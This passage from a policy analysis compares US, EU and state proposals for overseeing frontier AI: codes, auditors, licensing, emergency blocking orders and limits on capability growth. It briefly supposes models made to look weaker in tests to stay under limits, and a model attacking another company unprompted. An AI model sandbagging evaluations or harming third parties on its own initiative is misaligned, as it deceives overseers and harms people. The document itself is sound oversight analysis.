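The code depends on providers to notice and report important changes honestly, and on the AI Office to have enough specialists to challenge them. It also moves important decisions from elected lawmakers to unelected drafters, who held separate workshops with providers. This gave companies a second chance to influence their duties after the Parliament and the Council had finished. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not simply for departing from the code. This limits the damage a badly written code could do, but also what the code can achieve.

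The code addresses long-term risks more than near-term harms, though its copyright chapter deals with a current grievance and its chapter on manipulation risks could apply to products already in use. The EU handles most near-term harms from AI through separate rules, which cover high-risk systems and ban nudifier apps.

### Independent auditors

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, separated checking whether a developer kept its promises from judging whether those promises were good enough. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have needed a yearly audit of whether they complied with their frameworks. The very largest would also have had to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge continuously whether their precautions were adequate. The bill called precautions adequate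 if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so the IVO would have had to weigh, for example, medical advances against a small chance of mass death.

Illinois was the third state to pass a frontier law. Its SB 315 adds independent audits to the duties that California and New York impose. Bullock worries about auditors whom the companies choose and pay, a problem with a well-known precedent in accounting. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen failed to stop the accounting fraud that destroyed Enron. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

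As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage, which would have given them a commercial reason to meet the certifiers' standards. The certifiers could have updated those standards whenever models changed. But victims would have found it harder to win compensation if a certifier had made a mistake, and developers could have bought the same legal protection from the most lenient certifier as from the strictest.

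Supporters of private verifiers argue that governments cannot run the tests themselves because adequate tests do not exist yet. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says that the best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Supporters say a licensed market would attract money and talent to the field. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model. In an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act carried by Capitol Releases, he calls for competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

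The tests are indeed missing, but that doesn't show that private firms would develop them faster than government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a response to a policy blueprint from OpenAI, points out that there are only about five frontier labs. With so few labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The small number also weakens competition, since an auditor with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

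Another proposal is an industry body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokers. FINRA, which is funded by industry fees, writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them. An AI version could draw on the developers' own specialists and revise its standards within weeks. It could also give smaller companies a rulebook they lack the resources to write themselves.

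The comparison is incomplete because FINRA relies heavily on a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA. The SEC approves most of its rule changes and can overturn its penalties. An AI body without such an agency above it could not compel a developer to join or stay, so a company facing a serious penalty could leave. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, and no single broker is indispensable to it. A body with five dominant members would find it much harder to punish one of them, particularly if their executives sat on its board. The September accord has the same weakness, because no public agency enforces the six companies' promise to hire auditors.

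In the example, a yearly audit would probably come after the update's release and cover eight or nine updates at once. The auditor might discover in December that the developer had skipped a promised cyber test in April. The finding could lead to a fine and better conduct the next year, but it would not have kept the April model off the market. An IVO with continuous access could study the update in March and object before the launch, provided it had cyber specialists free then.

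Audits can address either near-term harms or long-term risks, because lawmakers can require auditors to examine hiring software as easily as biological risks. The state laws and federal drafts have mostly directed auditors to examine catastrophic risks.

### Approval before release and powers to block

Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 (Targeted News Service carried the announcement). The bill would create a licensing system that requires developers of advanced models to get approval before a release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Independent verification organisations would test the models, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

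An older Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), proposed a federal testing programme to give lawmakers data for later rules. The MONITOR Act would instead let officials use test results immediately to decide whether a particular model may be sold.

The revised FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Lori Trahan, would let developers release models unless the government intervened. This matters most when officials are too busy to act. Dangerous models would then reach the market without review, whereas a licensing system would keep all unreviewed models off the market and so delay useful ones.

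| 12 April update | Government decision | Developer's later updates ready by then |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing, 30-day review | 12 May | None |
| Licensing, 90-day review | 11 July | Two (24 May and 5 July) |
| Emergency order under the July FRONTIER text | Possible within days of a referral | None |

The table assumes that the licensing review starts on 12 April. The 30-day review period matches the access period in Executive Order 14409, and the 90-day period matches the order's earlier draft. Neither figure comes from the MONITOR Act. By the end of a 90-day review, the developer would already have wanted to replace the model twice, so officials would need a quick procedure for successors or a rule letting the developer withdraw the older application.

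Under the emergency-order provisions in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by Trahan's office, a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary. The secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order to suspend or restrict the model. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

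If the verifier reached its finding on 12 April and the secretary acted on 16 April, the provisional order would run until 31 May and a final order until 29 August. The developer would have three more updates ready in that time, and officials would have to decide whether each was a new model or a modified version of the restricted one. The July bill gave the regulator 180 days, about four of this developer's release cycles, to define a substantial modification.

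But a marked gain in cyber ability would not be enough for an order. The government would have to find a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that helped criminals break into many small companies, one at a time, might never meet that test. The high bar protects developers from arbitrary decisions, and the July bill went further by making these orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on such grounds. That would have ruled out another surprise export control letter for the same purpose.

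Thresholds are another weak point. The July bill applied to models above 10^26 FLOP and to three tiers of developer. A "large" developer had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion. The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a company could build an equally dangerous model for less money and escape the strictest duties, and the regulator would need Congress to reimpose them.

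The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a release gate is effective only to the extent that the testing agency can keep pace with every frontier release. The July bill did little to provide that capacity. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the June draft would have established CAISI in law. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the July bill for not mentioning CAISI, giving nearly all its duties to a new under secretary, and dropping the $100 million a year and the special pay for technical experts. A regulator without those experts would have to trust the verifiers it was supposed to supervise.

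Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three current bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. It would therefore fall short of what Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups asked of the Senate in September. The groups said the minimum they would accept was for the government, "not AI companies", to set enforceable standards. A regulator that can block a model but has no published standard could also treat similar companies differently.

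Both bills mainly address long-term risks. Licensing could in principle cover near-term harms too, if developers had to show, before selling a model, that it would not produce sexual deepfakes. But approval works poorly for harms that depend on how customers use a model, as when a landlord uses it to screen tenants, because nobody can test every such use in advance.

### Limits on the pace of development

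The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because it would let officials slow the technology as well as speed up oversight. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a full discussion draft on 2 December. Because Maloy is a Republican, the bill is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties, incident reports and emergency powers, and calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

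Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. This testing would cover the period before release, which the EU's rules may not cover. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

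*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues for placing examiners inside AI companies, comparing them with the Pentagon staff who work in defence contractors' factories and watch weapons being built. It also proposes hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, with safeguards that increase at each level. Agencies would publish the levels within six months. Such a scale stays useful longer than a list of models because a new model can go into the level its abilities require, as long as testers can measure those abilities.

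Examiners who spend years in one company may come to share its view of its problems, or hope for a job there. The US nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors between sites partly to prevent this. AI examiners would be under more pressure than most because the labs can pay them far more than the government can.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE Act would let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" and require a minimum of meaningful human oversight. They conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This power is the most unusual in the Act, and no other bill deals directly with the possibility that AI will speed up its own development.

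A limit on inputs is easier to check in advance, but better methods can undo it. Economists of AI often combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

E = C × A

where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the training methods compared with a starting year. If CAISI let a developer double its training compute each year and its methods became three times as efficient, effective compute would still grow sixfold. To hold that growth to threefold, CAISI would have to freeze training compute altogether. If efficiency rose tenfold, the developer would have to cut its compute to 30% of the previous year's.

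A limit on capability avoids this problem because it applies to the result of training, but officials can only measure that after at least some of the training is done. They would also have to choose which abilities count. The April update might raise a general index by two points, well within any plausible limit, while doubling the model's cyber score. A separate limit for each dangerous ability would catch that, but it would also give developers a reason to make their models look weaker in tests to stay within the limits.

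If the SAFE Act were fully in force, government evaluators would see the update, probably in March, before the developer's own staff could use it. They could test it against a cyber standard and, if CAISI had set a limit, check whether six weeks of progress had exceeded it. The developer might then have to add safeguards, restrict access or stop improving the model's cyber ability for a while. If the model later attacked another company without being instructed to, that company could sue.

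The commerce secretary would gain emergency halting powers almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months after it became law. The developer in the example would ship 13 more updates in that time. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem, but CAISI would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards. An emergency order would be hard to justify before those evaluators could supply evidence.

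The bill also assumes that slowing American developers would slow AI as a whole. Developers in other countries could keep going, and the best open-weight models are not far behind the closed ones. A limit that applied only in the United States would cause the longest delay for abilities that nobody else was close to reaching. For abilities that foreign labs already had, it might cause American companies to lose their lead without making anyone much safer.

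The limits on pace address only long-term risks. The liability rule is broader, since it could compensate someone harmed by an AI agent tomorrow, even if the damage is small. It would not help a job applicant rejected by biased software unless courts treated the rejection as an unintended action by the model.

### Speed, expertise and the influence of industry

| Design | Speed for the 12 April update | Expertise needed | Accountability | Risk of capture by industry |
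|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks (SB 53, RAISE) | Report due by launch | Mostly in companies; state needs some to check | Public can compare promises with conduct; fines are small | High, because companies write their own limits |
| Revisable code (EU) | New assessment before launch; questions probably later | Drafters and AI Office specialists | Commission can enforce the Act; elected lawmakers have little say over the code | Medium, through consultations and revisions |
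| Independent auditors (Illinois, SB 813, FINRA model) | Months later if audits are yearly; before launch if access is continuous | Private specialists, plus officials who can supervise them | Depends on a public agency above the auditor | High if developers choose and pay; lower with strict licensing |
| Approval or blocking (MONITOR, FRONTIER) | Before launch under MONITOR; within days of a referral under FRONTIER's July text | Many testers, available at short notice | Officials make the decision; FRONTIER's July text also provided for court review | Medium, because officials rely on private verifiers |
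| Limits on pace (SAFE) | Before internal use, but only 18 months after enactment | Most of all, including resident evaluators | Officials set the limits and can answer to Congress for them | Medium, through close contact and job offers |

The ratings for capture are judgements, and the details of each law could change them. For example, an auditor would have much less reason to please the developer if a regulator assigned auditors at random than if the developer picked its own.

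Companies can also influence a rule before it is adopted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. Under the draft, developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk on the scale of SB 53's catastrophes, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

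Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it reflected policies the company had advocated since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. That is plausible, because the administration stopped access to Fable 5 in June without having to show that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft's narrower power would also have protected companies from unexplained decisions like the one Anthropic faced then. Lawmakers can learn a lot from developers' drafts, but they should expect each draft to leave the developer's own business intact.

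None of the three current federal bills would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from July, when the FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. If one of the bills passed as written, the developer in the example would have to give California a transparency report, the EU a model report and a federal regulator its test results, all for the same update. Much of the content would overlap, so an agreed format could save the developer weeks of work without weakening the rules.

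Congress can draft bills quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act came only seven weeks after the June discussion draft. But according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred the bill to committee on the day it was introduced, 23 July, and it was still there in September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors will almost certainly have to take all three proposals to the next Congress. The SAFE Act is still a discussion draft, and its 18-month wait would begin only after a president signed it.
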